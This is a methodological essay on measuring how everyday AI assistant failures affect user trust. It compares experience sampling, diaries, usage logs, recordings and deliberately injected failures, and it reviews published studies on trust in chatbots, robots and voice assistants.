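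An eighteenth volunteer, in the event-contingent group, recorded only three episodes, and Cobb and Gross left that person out of the analysis. Forgetting to report is the main weakness of the event-contingent method, so the exclusion makes the method look more dependable than it was. Another member of that group admitted to forgetting and having to find a way to remember. In the prompted group, five of the six described the notifications as both useful reminders and interruptions. Event-contingent reports suit rare events best, but the events in this study were the ends of ordinary episodes, which happen all day long.

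### How many failures each schedule catches

Suppose 30 people use an AI assistant for 14 days and each encounters an average of 0.5 failures a day. Together they would encounter 210 failures (30 × 0.5 × 14).

In one version of the study, each person gets six random prompts a day and reports any failure from the previous 15 minutes. If people answer every prompt and the windows don't overlap, the windows cover 90 minutes of a 16-hour waking day, or 9.4%, so people would report about 20 of the 210 failures. In another version, people file a report each time the assistant fails. If they report 60% of failures, the researcher receives 126 reports.

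Event-contingent reports would yield more failures than random prompts even if participants were careless, as long as they reported more than 9.4% of the failures. To catch 126 failures with random prompts, the researcher would have to cover 60% of the day. That would take about 38 prompts a day, or six prompts that each covered the past 96 minutes. With the longer period, participants would have to rely more on memory, which the method is meant to avoid.

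Twenty failures among 30 participants also average only about 0.66 per person. If failures occur independently, about half of the participants would never report one and only about four would report two or more, leaving almost no data on how the same person reacts to different failures. With 126 reports, the average is 4.2 per person.

Random prompts are better for estimating how often failures occur. Chance alone decided which failures fell inside a window, so dividing the 20 by 9.4% gives an estimated total of about 210, with a standard error of nearly 50. The 126 event-contingent reports can't provide such an estimate unless the researcher knows what share of failures participants reported. Participants may well report the irritating failures and skip the rest.

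The prompts also collect 2,520 trust ratings (30 × 14 × 6), and the roughly 2,500 that follow no recent failure show each person's normal level of trust. Event-contingent reports alone contain no ratings from uneventful moments, so a researcher could not tell whether a rating of 55 after a failure was a drop or that person's usual answer. A sensible compromise would be to collect a report after each failure and add two random prompts a day, which would supply up to 840 ordinary ratings. Each failure report could also trigger a few follow-up questions, for example ten minutes later, an hour later and the next morning, to see whether trust recovers.

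### Wording the questions

A momentary questionnaire has to be short because people answer it in the middle of something else. For AI failures, it might read:

*How much do you trust ChatGPT right now to help with your work, from 0 to 100? Have you used it in the past 15 minutes? If so, did it do anything you did not want or expect, or not do something you asked for? What happened?*

The trust question comes first so that a reminder of the failure does not lower the rating. It names a product and a purpose because people may trust a chatbot to suggest recipes but not to explain a contract. Araujo (2026), in *Unpacking the dynamics of generative AI use in our daily lives*, adds that users may trust the chatbot, the technology or the company behind it. If the question mentioned only "AI", a participant might rate ChatGPT at noon and OpenAI in the evening, after reading the news, and the researcher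 would wrongly record the difference as a change in trust.

The last question is open-ended because fixed options can determine the result in advance. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) says that researchers who use them in experience sampling risk recovering the structure they built into the questionnaire. For example, Baughan and colleagues' list of 12 failure sources would put every report from a voice assistant user into one of 12 categories, even reports that fit none of them. Open-ended answers take longer to write and analyse, so a study might collect them only for failures.

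The questionnaire must also specify the period it asks about. Courtney and Dunton give examples from "currently" and "past 10 min" to "today" and "since waking", and warn that the period affects how much recall bias enters the answers. The time allowed for answering also matters. If a prompt about the past 15 minutes arrives at 3 p.m. and the participant answers at 5 p.m., her answer covers a period that was not randomly selected, and she may have answered then because nothing was happening. Researchers can let each questionnaire expire after 15 minutes, but they then lose answers from people who were busy.

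### Comparing people with themselves

Researchers can use repeated ratings to test whether people who encounter more failures trust the system less than other people do, and whether a given person trusts it less than usual after a failure. They can't separate these effects with a single survey. *Impact of a Momentary Mindfulness Intervention on Rumination* defines the within-person effect of an intervention as how much more or less of an outcome someone reports on occasions when they are exposed to it. For an AI failure, this effect is how much more or less someone trusts the system after the failure, which is what most designers want to know.

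The two answers can even have opposite signs. In this invented example, each user rates her trust on two days:

| User | Day with fewer failures | Day with more failures |
|---|---|---|
| Light user | 0 failures, trust 55 | 2 failures, trust 45 |
| Regular user | 1 failure, trust 65 | 3 failures, trust 55 |
| Heavy user | 2 failures, trust 75 | 4 failures, trust 65 |

Each user trusts the assistant less on the day she meets more failures, by 5 points for each additional failure. But people who trust an assistant more also use it more, so they meet more failures. The heavy user averages three failures a day and a trust rating of 70, while the light user averages one failure and a rating of 50, so across users each additional failure goes with 10 points more trust. A regression that ignored who gave each rating would mix the within-user and between-user patterns and give an estimate that each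 failure raises trust by 1 point.

The remedy is to split the number of failures into two parts, a step called person-mean centring. The researcher calculates each user's average and then subtracts it from that user's figure for each day. Both parts go into the model:

trust = constant + W × (failures that day − user's average) + B × (user's average) + user's own level + error

Here W is the within-person effect (−5) and B is the difference between people (+10). The "user's own level" accounts for people who rate high or low whatever happens. *From Who experiences stress to When It Occurs* uses the same procedure to separate who experiences stress from when they experience it.

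This has happened in practice. In *Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions*, people reported more loss of interest when they used fewer apps than usual, but people who habitually used fewer apps than others did not. The estimated association across people was slightly in the opposite direction and not significant.

Comparing people with themselves removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as age, job and general willingness to trust, but not of things that change from day to day. The day before a deadline, someone may give an assistant harder tasks, meet more failures and be in a worse mood, so the deadline may explain a low rating as much as the failures do. Information about timing helps a little. *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning* followed Chinese design students over 14 teaching days. When students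 used AI more than usual on one day, they tended to be more confident about their design learning the next day, and higher confidence also predicted more use the following day. A daily survey that ignored the order of events could not have separated these two effects. To study AI failures this way, a researcher would compare the change in ratings from before a failure to after it with the usual change between two ratings when nothing failed.

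### Diaries, logs and sound recordings

Evening diaries require less effort from participants than prompts do. In the example above, 30 people would write 420 entries in 14 days, about 165 of them on days with at least one failure, and the entries could in principle cover all 210 failures. However, participants would give their ratings hours after the failures, and a single rating would have to cover a day with two failures. Courtney and Dunton also note that when people sum up a longer period, the most intense or most recent moment can outweigh everything else. A diary entry is still much closer in time to the event than an interview a month later.

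Usage logs require no effort from participants and record the exact time and wording of every exchange. They don't record attitudes, so some researchers link them to questionnaires. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers matched survey answers to users' accounts and ran automated classifiers on transcripts of their voice conversations to detect emotional content. They did not store the text or analyse it in any other way. A similar classifier could be used to detect failures and would be less intrusive than a diary, although Potts and Sudhof's walkaways show how little it could reveal about what the user noticed.

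Logs from voice assistants can also misrecord what the user said. One of Mahmood and colleagues' participants asked Alexa about "Joe Biden's family, his parents". The log contains a request about "virus family, his parents", followed by a description of a virus, so the log alone shows a strange question and a fairly reasonable answer. The sound recording shows that Alexa misheard the man, and that he congratulated it even though it had answered the wrong question.

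### Four weeks of recordings from 15 homes

Mahmood and colleagues placed Amazon Echo Dot speakers in the homes of 19 people, aged 66 to 94, who lived alone or as couples. A recorder beside each speaker kept running for ten seconds after Alexa's light went off, to catch what people said when an exchange had gone wrong. A red light showed participants when the recorder was running. Mahmood and colleagues decided against a device that listens all the time, to protect participants' privacy.

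The team matched the recordings to Alexa's own logs and coded each exchange for whether there was an error, what kind it was and whether the user showed any sign of recognising it. One recorder broke, so for that home they had only the logs. Of the errors, 98% led to a breakdown in the conversation. Participants recognised about 80% of the breakdowns. This is probably a minimum, because someone who noticed an error but walked away without showing it would not have been counted.

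Participants seldom reacted aloud, and how often they did depended on the type of error. The table leaves out three error types, with 39 cases in total.

| What went wrong | Cases | Drew a reaction | Fixed on the next try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa woke when nobody meant to call it | 15 | 40% | 6.7% |
| Alexa took in only part of the request | 29 | 20.7% | 27.6% |
| Alexa misheard the words | 40 | 20% | 35% |
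| Alexa heard the words but mistook the intention | 204 | 18.1% | 27% |
| Alexa replied that it could not help | 130 | 14.6% | 10.8% |
| The user said the wrong wake word | 49 | 8.2% | 30.6% |
| Alexa did not take in the request | 69 | 4.3% | 36.2% |
| Alexa took in the request but did not respond | 57 | 0% | 17.5% |

Accidental activations drew a reaction in 6 of 15 cases and unheard requests in 3 of 69. An assistant that speaks unprompted interrupts people and may startle them, while silence gives them nothing to respond to. The numbers are small, and one talkative participant could account for several of the six reactions. But the same pattern appeared when Alexa registered a request and then did nothing, as participants said nothing in all 57 cases.

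Users still noticed many of these silences. Of the 69 unheard requests, 25 succeeded on the next try, so in at least those cases the user must have realised something was wrong. A researcher who listened only for complaints would have found three. Quick repairs like these may be why none of Baughan and colleagues' interviewees mentioned a missed trigger.

Because the recorder depended on Alexa's light, the recordings can't show how often Alexa failed to wake up. Several of the unheard requests in the published transcripts are follow-up questions, which the recorder caught because it was still running. Asking participants to press a button whenever Alexa didn't respond would have recorded some of the missed wake-ups without an always-on microphone.

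The number of failures also depends on whether failed retries count separately. Many of the 632 errors were failed attempts to fix an earlier error. When Mahmood and colleagues counted each original error and its failed retries as one, 346 remained, and users eventually solved 46% of them. Over 15 homes and 28 days, the rate was 1.5 failures per home per day with retries counted separately and 0.8 with them grouped. Users tried to recover from 65% of errors, mostly by repeating the request, so software that sent users a question after each repetition would have reached many of the failures they noticed.

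These error rates are out of date because they come from an Alexa that expected set phrases. Of 251 exchanges about reminders, 88 went wrong, mostly because people tried to silence a ringing reminder with words such as "thank you" or "I got it". In the third week, the team added access to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) through the speaker, but participants in only four homes tried it. The gap between noticing a failure and saying something about it still applies to newer assistants.

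The study also did not measure trust after each error. The recorded reactions are a poor substitute, because they include 14 cases of laughter and six of thanks as well as ten negative comments. Experience-sampling questionnaires would complement the recordings of what happened by showing what the user made of it.

### What repeated measurements of trust in generative AI have found

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured trust in generative AI more than once. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students rated their trust in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot after a first session and again after longer use. After the first session, 49.3% trusted it more and 16.9% trusted it less. Increases in trust were more common after first use, and decreases were more common after longer use (p = 0.03). Even so, students agreed more strongly after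 longer use that Copilot's output was as good as a highly competent person's.

Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 27 young Swedes and Norwegians three times over four weeks in 2024 while they used My AI, the chatbot built into Snapchat. Some participants found it increasingly natural to ask the chatbot things, while others became more critical as they noticed inaccuracies or advertising, and several said they would stop using it. The group's average trust could have stayed level despite these individual changes.

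Within the same group, trust can also rise in one respect and fall in another. In the three survey waves of *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants rated AI as increasingly reliable, but their ratings of how safely it handled data fell from 5.5 to 4.9 between the second wave and the third. Use alone does not always change trust. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, trust in chatbots was almost the same after five days of friendly conversation with one (3.30) as after five days of keeping a journal (3.25).

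Surveys taken weeks apart can show that trust changed, but not which event changed it. By the time the programming students rated Copilot again, they had seen many of its suggestions, good and bad. They could have lost trust because of one serious bug, because of many small ones, or because the novelty that had raised their first ratings had worn off.

Diaries come closer to individual events. In *Generative Confidants*, 24 people wrote an entry immediately or within a few hours after each conversation in which they sought emotional support from a chatbot. One participant wrote that the chatbot's replies had left them feeling unseen, and suspected that their own standing instructions were the cause. By the next entry, they had changed the instructions and felt "more seen". A month later, they might have told an interviewer only that the chatbot was good. Thirteen participants worried about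 misleading or inappropriate replies, and one described a chatbot that started flirting while its user was confiding in it.

The diary was sparse, with 92 entries in two weeks. That is fewer than four per person, and the minimum was three. This is enough to illustrate a change in trust but not to estimate how much a bad reply reduces it. The diary also couldn't record how participants first came to trust chatbots, because that happened before it began. Half of them described starting with scepticism or a sense that AI was inevitable, but these accounts come from the interviews and therefore from memory.

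Researchers have used more frequent sampling in studies of AI, but mostly to answer other questions. In *Living the Novel* (2025), 12 people who chatted with characters from novels received two or three semi-random questionnaires a day for five days about where they had used the system, whether anything had interrupted them and how easily they resumed. In *Examining the Impact of Daily AI-Supported Work on Employee Outcomes*, 173 people in the United States kept a ten-day diary. They were more likely to see AI-supported work as a challenge on days when they had more of it.

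The best evidence on trust comes from slightly earlier work with gig drivers for apps such as Uber and DoorDash. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. The drivers rated their trust repeatedly while using the tool for their own work. Their trust and willingness to rely on it depended on how accurate they judged its estimates to be. A wrong estimate is an AI failure by the definition used here, and these failures concerned the drivers' real income.

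Chen and colleagues also compared four ways of presenting the estimates. Drivers shown a range of possible earnings trusted the tool more, although the researchers had expected ranges to lower trust by drawing attention to the tool's errors. More detailed estimates and cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low. Someone who has seen a range may not regard a disappointing week as a failure, which is a reason to record what users expected as well as what happened.

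Studies that ask people to report AI failures as they occur, and to rate their trust each time, are very hard to find. The closest is *How Employees Respond to AI Performance Shortfalls* (Yu, Shao and Mo, 2026), which used within-person comparisons in three studies to examine how employees react when AI performs worse than they expected. These shortfalls led to some responses that improved employees' performance and others that harmed their well-being, depending on what employees believed about their future opportunities. The abstract does not report any effect on trust.

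Such studies are lacking, but the tools to run them exist. *Dyadic* (2026) describes a research platform that can place survey questions inside a conversation with an AI after a set time, after a set number of messages, or when the chat ends. The platform links each answer to the preceding messages. A researcher following a conversation live can also send a question by hand, and so could ask about trust one message after the AI gets something wrong.

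## The case for causing failures on purpose

Researchers who question a user right after a failure can learn how much she trusts the system at that moment, but not how much she would have trusted it if it had worked. Her ratings after successful requests are a poor substitute, because failures tend to happen on hard tasks, which can lower her ratings even when the AI gets them right.

An invented example shows how far off the answer can be. A programmer gives a coding assistant 500 easy requests and 500 hard ones, and it fails on 5% of the easy requests and 25% of the hard ones. After an easy request, she rates her trust at 80 if the assistant succeeded and 75 if it failed. After a hard request, she rates it at 70 if the assistant succeeded and 65 if it failed, because even a correct answer took a lot of checking. Each failure therefore lowers her rating by 5 points. But 125 of the 150 failures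 come from hard requests, so her average rating is 66.7 after a failure and 75.6 after a success, and a researcher who compared those averages would report a loss of 8.9 points instead of 5.

The researcher could compare hard requests only with other hard ones, but would need to measure difficulty well, along with anything else that makes both failures and low ratings more likely.

Failures also cluster among certain users. Nine of Baughan and colleagues' 12 interviewees described an assistant mishearing them, and some blamed their accent or speaking another language. One concluded that the assistant could not understand them at all when they spoke another language. These users may have had a low opinion of voice assistants for years, so researchers can't attribute all of their low trust to the failures recorded in a two-week study.

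With failure injection, researchers choose at random which requests fail. If the programmer's assistant failed on a random 5% of her requests, about half the failures would fall on easy ones, and the gap between the two averages would be close to the true 5 points. Random assignment also evens out influences nobody thought to measure, such as her mood or a deadline.

### Assigning the type, timing and severity of a failure

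Researchers can also randomly assign the kind of failure a person meets, when it comes and how bad it is. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people saw a simulated AI label 14 images. The AI made at most one mistake, which was always to flag something harmless as dangerous. Each person played either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media. The mistake was either severe or mild, and it came on the first image, on the last, at a random point or not at all. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the 16 resulting versions. To avoid relying on their own idea of severity, they first asked 117 other people to rate 30 candidate images.

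Average trust was 3.03 out of 5 in the groups with severe mistakes and 3.27 in those with mild ones. The difference remained significant after excluding people who had seen no mistake (p = 0.043), and trust was lowest when a severe mistake came last. Participants rated their trust only once, at the end, so the results allow comparisons between groups but don't show how each person's trust fell and recovered.

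### Three ways to plant a failure

The simplest method is to script everything the AI will show. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to judge six job applicants from their CVs and a suitability score that supposedly came from an algorithm. The researchers had written the scores, using assessments by six graduate students as the correct answer. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low, an error they chose after testing smaller ones on 16 people. Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale after each applicant, and their ratings were 0.44 points higher when the score was accurate. Scripting gives everyone the same failures, but it only works if the researcher can predict what participants will ask for.

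A hidden human operator can handle less predictable requests. In this approach, called the Wizard of Oz method, participants believe they are using an autonomous machine while a person in another room controls it. The operator had a smaller role in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026). Participants were told that the robot was autonomous, and it did move by itself, but an experimenter next door watched it and told it which piece to place and when. The failures were programmed into the robot. An operator who had to improvise them might unintentionally make some more obvious than others.

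The third method is to make a working system fail on purpose. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024) had 65 people direct a simulated robot arm that stored cargo on the International Space Station. On each of ten trials, the software randomly selected one of two algorithms. Gamma put every item in the right place, while Echo misplaced half of them. The screen showed which algorithm was running, so people could lose trust in Echo without losing trust in Gamma. A voice assistant or chatbot that failed at random in someone's home would have no such label, so its failures would reduce trust in the whole product.

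Participants in that study could move a trust slider whenever they liked. This interrupts people less than a fixed question after every trial, but it leaves no rating when they didn't think about their trust or saw no reason to change it.

### Rating trust after every decision

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, used a fixed question. They showed 75 people 150 pictures for two seconds each, then had them write about famous people for four minutes to make the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, participants saw two pictures, picked the one they recognised, received an algorithm's recommendation and picked again. They then saw whether their final choice was right and marked their trust on a slider, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The algorithm was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, so participants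 saw it fail 12, 8 or 4 times.

The table gives the average change in trust from one trial to the next. It leaves out two combinations that hardly ever occurred.

| First choice | Recommendation | Final choice | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
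| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

One failure lowered trust about as much as three successes raised it. The change after a single failure or success did not differ significantly between the three groups, but the effect of the failures accumulated, and trust after the last trial averaged 81.6 in the most reliable group, 73.8 in the middle one and 56.6 in the least reliable. People could hardly miss these failures, because the screen always showed whether their final answer was right.

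Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between −5.0 and −3.7 to outcome bias, the tendency to judge the same bad advice more harshly when it leads to a bad result. But participants chose whether to take the advice, so this part of the experiment was not randomized. They may have taken it when they trusted the algorithm more and so had more trust to lose.

The method goes back to an experiment by Lee and Moray (1992), which Yang and colleagues summarise. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. A pump failed on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after both faults. Lee and Moray predicted each rating from the one before it, the plant's output and whether there had been a fault, roughly as follows:

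trust now = constant + *a* × (trust last time) + *b* × (output) + *c* × (fault) + error

The term *a* measures carry-over, the fraction of an earlier change in trust that remains at the next rating. If *a* were 0.6, a fault that lowered trust by 10 points would still lower it by 6 points one trial later and by 3.6 points after two, all else being equal.

### How much trust comes back

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks from the construction industry. In one task it brought them foam bricks, and in the other it went to a storage area and reported how many bricks were left. In each task the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face. It then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The table gives average trust out of 100, which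 was 65.3 before the students had worked with the robot.

| When students rated their trust | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a short pause | 65.2 | 61.0 |

In the counting task, trust fell by 20.1 points and rose by 7.7 after the apology, a recovery of 38%. In the delivery task, the recovery was 44%. Every student received the apology, so some of the rise might have happened without it as the annoyance wore off. The apology plausibly had some effect, though, because questionnaire ratings of how friendly and communicative the robot was recovered more than ratings of its competence.

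A failure lowered trust ratings by around 20 points here and by around 4 in the picture experiment, although both used a scale from 0 to 100. One reason may be that the students had seen the robot succeed only once before it failed, while most of the algorithm's failures came after many correct recommendations. The happy face may also have raised the rating before the failure. A designer would be unwise to assume that either number applies to another product.

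Tabatabaei and colleagues studied repeated robot failures. Their 54 participants each solved six tangram puzzles with a robot, which failed in the second, fourth and sixth. It either froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper on nothing and carried on as if it were holding something. Eighteen people saw the same failure three times, and the other 36 saw a different one each time.

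Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle to 5.69 after the first failure. Later failures did not lower it much further, and it made no significant difference whether they were of the same type or different types (p = 0.36). However, the severity of one failure affected trust after the next. When the robot misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the problem, even if it could not say what had gone wrong. When it froze, acknowledging the problem made no significant difference.

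Participants did not rate the robot after the third and fifth puzzles, in which it made no mistakes. Trust may have recovered during those puzzles and fallen again at the next failure, or it may have stayed low throughout. The published averages fit both possibilities, and two more short questionnaires would have shown which happened. A group whose robot never failed would also have helped, because some of the first drop could be due to the novelty wearing off.

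Recovery can also depend on the task. In *Do Mistakes Matter?*, Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024) had one robot wipe shaving cream off people's legs and another feed them with a spoon. Each robot worked properly for three trials and then made three errors over the next six. Among the ten younger adults, trust in the bathing robot fell at first but returned to its starting level while the errors continued. Their trust in the feeding robot fell and stayed down. The nine older adults tried only the feeding robot and showed no significant change in trust, but with nine people a fairly large change could go undetected.

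### Errors that people miss

A wrong sentence in a chatbot's answer is easier to overlook than a robot dropping a puzzle piece. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, planted such errors in answers shown to 180 people. Each participant worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with a list of firm requirements beside the chat. The researchers had used language models to write correct and faulty versions of every paragraph in advance, and the software assembled the answers from these. One answer met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one. For instance, an answer recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it installed within a week.

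At the end, the researchers explained both errors to each participant and asked whether they had noticed them. Of the 360 faulty answers, participants said they had noticed the error in 162 (45%), suspected something in 84 (23%) and noticed nothing in 114 (32%). They left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the error, and in about 90% of the others, including those where they had suspected something. Some of these reports of noticing may be hindsight, since people often feel they knew something all along once they have heard it. But in 72% of the 162 cases, participants had already described the error in a written request to the assistant.

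In a pilot study with 21 people, six found a broken requirement and only one found a factual error that contradicted the sources, so Zheng and colleagues dropped factual errors from the main experiment.

Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions from the assistant. They accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other half, but their trust in the assistant was not significantly different. All participants rated their trust only once, after seeing two faulty answers, so the experiment can't show how much each error reduced trust, whether any of that trust returned, or whether the loss affected trust in the next answer. The closest measure is participants' confidence in using a particular answer unchanged. Among those who weren't asked clarifying questions, it averaged 69.8 out of 100 for correct answers and 56.8 for faulty ones.

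When people overlook some of the planted failures, the average loss of trust is smaller than the loss from a failure they notice. If 45% of people notice a failure and lose 10 points each, and the rest lose none, the average loss is 4.5 points. A researcher who knows what share of people noticed can divide 4.5 by 0.45 to recover the 10, but only if unnoticed failures don't reduce trust. Comparing the people who noticed with those who did not can mislead, because noticing was not random. Careful readers may be more likely to notice a failure and may also have trusted the assistant less from the start.

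### A field experiment with a voice assistant

Baughan and colleagues did not work out a design for the field experiment they proposed. With 40 users and two weeks, it might look like this:

- 40 users × 10 requests a day × 14 days = 5,600 requests
- 5% of 5,600 = 280 injected failures
- 280 ÷ 12 types of failure = about 23 of each type

The software gives every request a 5% chance of failing. If a request is to fail, the software randomly chooses whether the assistant stays silent, mishears a word, cuts the user off or gives a wrong answer. It also picks 280 ordinary requests at random. Soon after each of these requests and each of the 280 failures, the user gets a question on her phone about how much she trusts the assistant, then one about whether it did what she wanted. With 40 users over 14 days, the 560 pairs of questions average one per person per day. Half follow ordinary requests,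 so users can't infer from being asked that the researchers have just planted a failure.

Ten requests a day may be an overestimate. The 15 homes that Mahmood and colleagues recorded averaged about six a day, which would give 168 injected failures, or 14 of each type.

Two of the 12 types of failure don't fit the scheme. One is an assistant waking when nobody has called it. No request precedes this failure, so the software would have to pick random moments to cause it and compare them with other random moments. The other is misunderstanding an ambiguous request, which can't happen with most requests for a timer because they aren't ambiguous.

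The effect of a failure is a difference between two averages:

effect = mean trust after injected failures − mean trust after ordinary requests

If trust ratings average 61 after injected failures and 68 after ordinary requests, an injected failure lowers trust by 7 points. The assistant will also fail on some of the ordinary requests, and the researchers should keep those ratings. Some of the requests chosen for injection would have failed anyway, so removing natural failures from the ordinary group alone would leave the injected group with harder requests on average. With those ratings kept, the result shows how much a failure lowers trust compared with the assistant's usual performance, which is slightly less than the drop compared with a perfect answer.

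### Repeated measures and carry-over

The 280 failure ratings come from only 40 people, about seven each, so the analysis should compare each person's ratings after failures with their own ratings after ordinary requests.

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 16 points between people and 12 points between occasions for the same person. Only the second figure affects the precision of comparisons within people. The table shows approximate standard errors if everyone answers every question and a failure affects everyone about equally. The margin of error is about twice the standard error.

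| Comparison | Number of ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All injected failures with ordinary requests | 280 and 280 | 1.0 |
| One of 12 types with ordinary requests | 23 and 280 | 2.6 |
| One of 12 types with another | 23 and 23 | 3.5 |
| One of four types with another | 70 and 70 | 2.0 |

The study would measure the average effect of a failure well, but it could not rank 12 types of failure. In the survey by Baughan and colleagues, ability ratings for an assistant that listens too long and one that doesn't respond differed by less than 3 points, and the study could not distinguish a difference that small from zero. It would easily detect a difference of 24 points, which is what the survey found between listening too long and misreading an ambiguous request. Researchers who mainly want to compare types would do better to inject only four, perhaps one for each stage at which a voice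 assistant can fail.

Each user meets an injected failure about every other day, so Monday's failure may still be lowering her trust when she answers a phone survey about an ordinary request on Tuesday. But the software decides at random, separately for each request, whether to inject a failure, so failures and ordinary requests are equally likely to have an earlier failure shortly before them. Any lingering loss of trust therefore lowers the averages for both by about the same amount, and the difference between them still gives the immediate effect.

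Carry-over is also interesting in itself, and the same data can measure it:

trust = user's own level + *A* × (injected failure now) + *C* × (injected failure in the past 24 hours) + error

If *A* is −7 and *C* is −3, users have on average regained a little over half the lost trust when they answer within a day of the failure. The study also assigned the earlier failures at random, so *C* doesn't simply reflect a tendency for bad days to follow one another. This model can't detect a permanent loss of trust that lowers every later rating. To detect that, the study would need a second group of users whose assistant has no injected failures.

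Carry-over biases results more when failures come in blocks. Hunsicker and colleagues showed each person a block of three accurate scores and a block of three inaccurate ones, in random order. If people who saw the inaccurate block first were still suspicious during the accurate one, they rated the accurate scores too low, and the true effect is larger than 0.44.

A field experiment can also measure reliance with almost no extra work. The software already counts requests, so researchers can check whether people make fewer of them in the day after an injected failure, and whether any drop is limited to the kind of task that went wrong.

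### Artificial stakes and short exposure

Critics of laboratory experiments object that participants have little to lose. Yang and colleagues paid a bonus of $1 to $5 for recognising pictures well. Zheng and colleagues promised 20 pence for careful answers, and nobody had to use the lock they chose. Freel and colleagues' military operators only imagined the danger, as they would have with a vignette. People who risk nothing may forgive a mistake that would have infuriated them at home, or not bother to look for it.

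The experiments are also short. The 40 picture trials took about nine minutes in the laboratory, and the six tangram puzzles took half an hour. Someone who has used the same assistant for three years has seen thousands of successes, and one more failure may hardly change how much she trusts it. That failure could also make her stop using it, which a half-hour experiment would not detect.

Moving the experiment into people's homes answers much of this criticism, because participants are then timing a real dinner with an assistant they already know. But researchers still can't cause serious failures. Tabatabaei and colleagues note that ethical constraints ruled out any failure that could cause damage or a safety risk, so they could vary severity only within a narrow range. Nor would an ethics committee let researchers delete participants' work at random. Causing failures on purpose therefore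 gives its best evidence on small, frequent failures, and recall remains the better source on rare, serious ones.

### Deception, consent and harm

Planted failures usually involve some deception, though the amount varies. Yang and colleagues told participants that the algorithm was imperfect but not how often it would be wrong. In the study by Tabatabaei and colleagues, participants knew the robot might make minor errors, but not how many or what kind. Wald and colleagues did not mention errors at all. Afterwards they asked participants whether they had suspected any of the errors were staged, then told them the truth and asked them not to tell anyone else.

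In a two-week study of someone's own assistant, it is harder to justify not telling them about planned failures. Researchers could state in the consent form that the assistant will sometimes perform worse than usual, and list the kinds of request that might be affected, without saying when this will happen. The warning makes the experiment more honest but may weaken it, because a user who suspects a planted failure may blame the researchers and go on trusting the assistant. Asking participants about their suspicions at the end, as Wald and colleagues did, would show how common this was. Researchers could also give half the participants a vaguer warning and check whether their ratings fall further after a failure.

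Even a trivial failure can do harm in some situations, so the software should never interfere with alarms, medication reminders, emergency calls, payments or anything the user asks while driving. Wrong answers need particular care because people may act on them even when the question is ordinary, like the person who asked about opening hours and drove to a closed Taco Bell. The assistant could correct a planted wrong answer within a minute, but then the study would measure trust after a corrected mistake. It may be better to plant wrong answers only where people are unlikely to act on them, such as in reply to questions about an actor's age. The software must exclude risky requests before it randomly chooses which requests will fail, so that the failed requests and those handled normally come from the same pool. The results will then apply only to that pool.

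People who never signed a consent form may also use a household's voice assistant. A child or a visitor may ask for a song and get no response, so every adult in the household should agree to the study, and anyone at home should be able to switch the failures off. At the debriefing, researchers can give participants a list of every failure they planted. Without this list, someone might stop using a product that had worked well, or go on believing a wrong answer that the researchers wrote.

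## Whether memory keeps a fair record of failures and trust

A researcher who plants failures in a study has a complete list of them. She could ask participants afterwards to list the failures they remember, then compare the two lists to see what they left out, added or changed. Published comparisons of this kind are very hard to find for everyday AI failures. Most of the evidence comes from research on people's memory for other things, such as pain, romantic relationships, a robot's performance and their own chatbot use.

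### Why a remembered count can be wrong

Suppose a voice assistant ignores its user 100 times in a month and interrupts her 20 times. She notices 60 of the ignored requests and all of the interruptions, but at the end of the month she remembers only 12 of each. A researcher who interviewed her then would record 12 failures of each kind, although the assistant ignored her five times as often as it interrupted her.

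The number she reports depends on several things at once:

reported failures = actual failures × share noticed × share remembered + net number misdated into the period

Cues can help a participant remember only the failures she noticed at the time. In Mahmood and colleagues' recordings, users gave no sign of recognising about one breakdown in five.

Users who misdate failures can overcount them. If failures come at a steady rate and a user counts everything from the past 45 days as part of the past 30, her total will be 50% too high. Misdating can also hide forgetting. If she forgets ten of this month's failures but counts ten from earlier months, her total will still be right. Dates matter more for AI than for most products because developers update their models often. A user who misdates a failure by a few weeks may attribute an old model's failure to its replacement.

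A researcher with access to usage logs could separate these errors. Minutes after each of a sample of logged failures, she would ask the user whether anything had gone wrong, to learn which failures the user noticed. A month later, she would ask the user to list and date the failures they remembered. Baughan and colleagues had no usage logs for their 12 interviewees, so they could not tell why no interviewee described an assistant that failed to respond.

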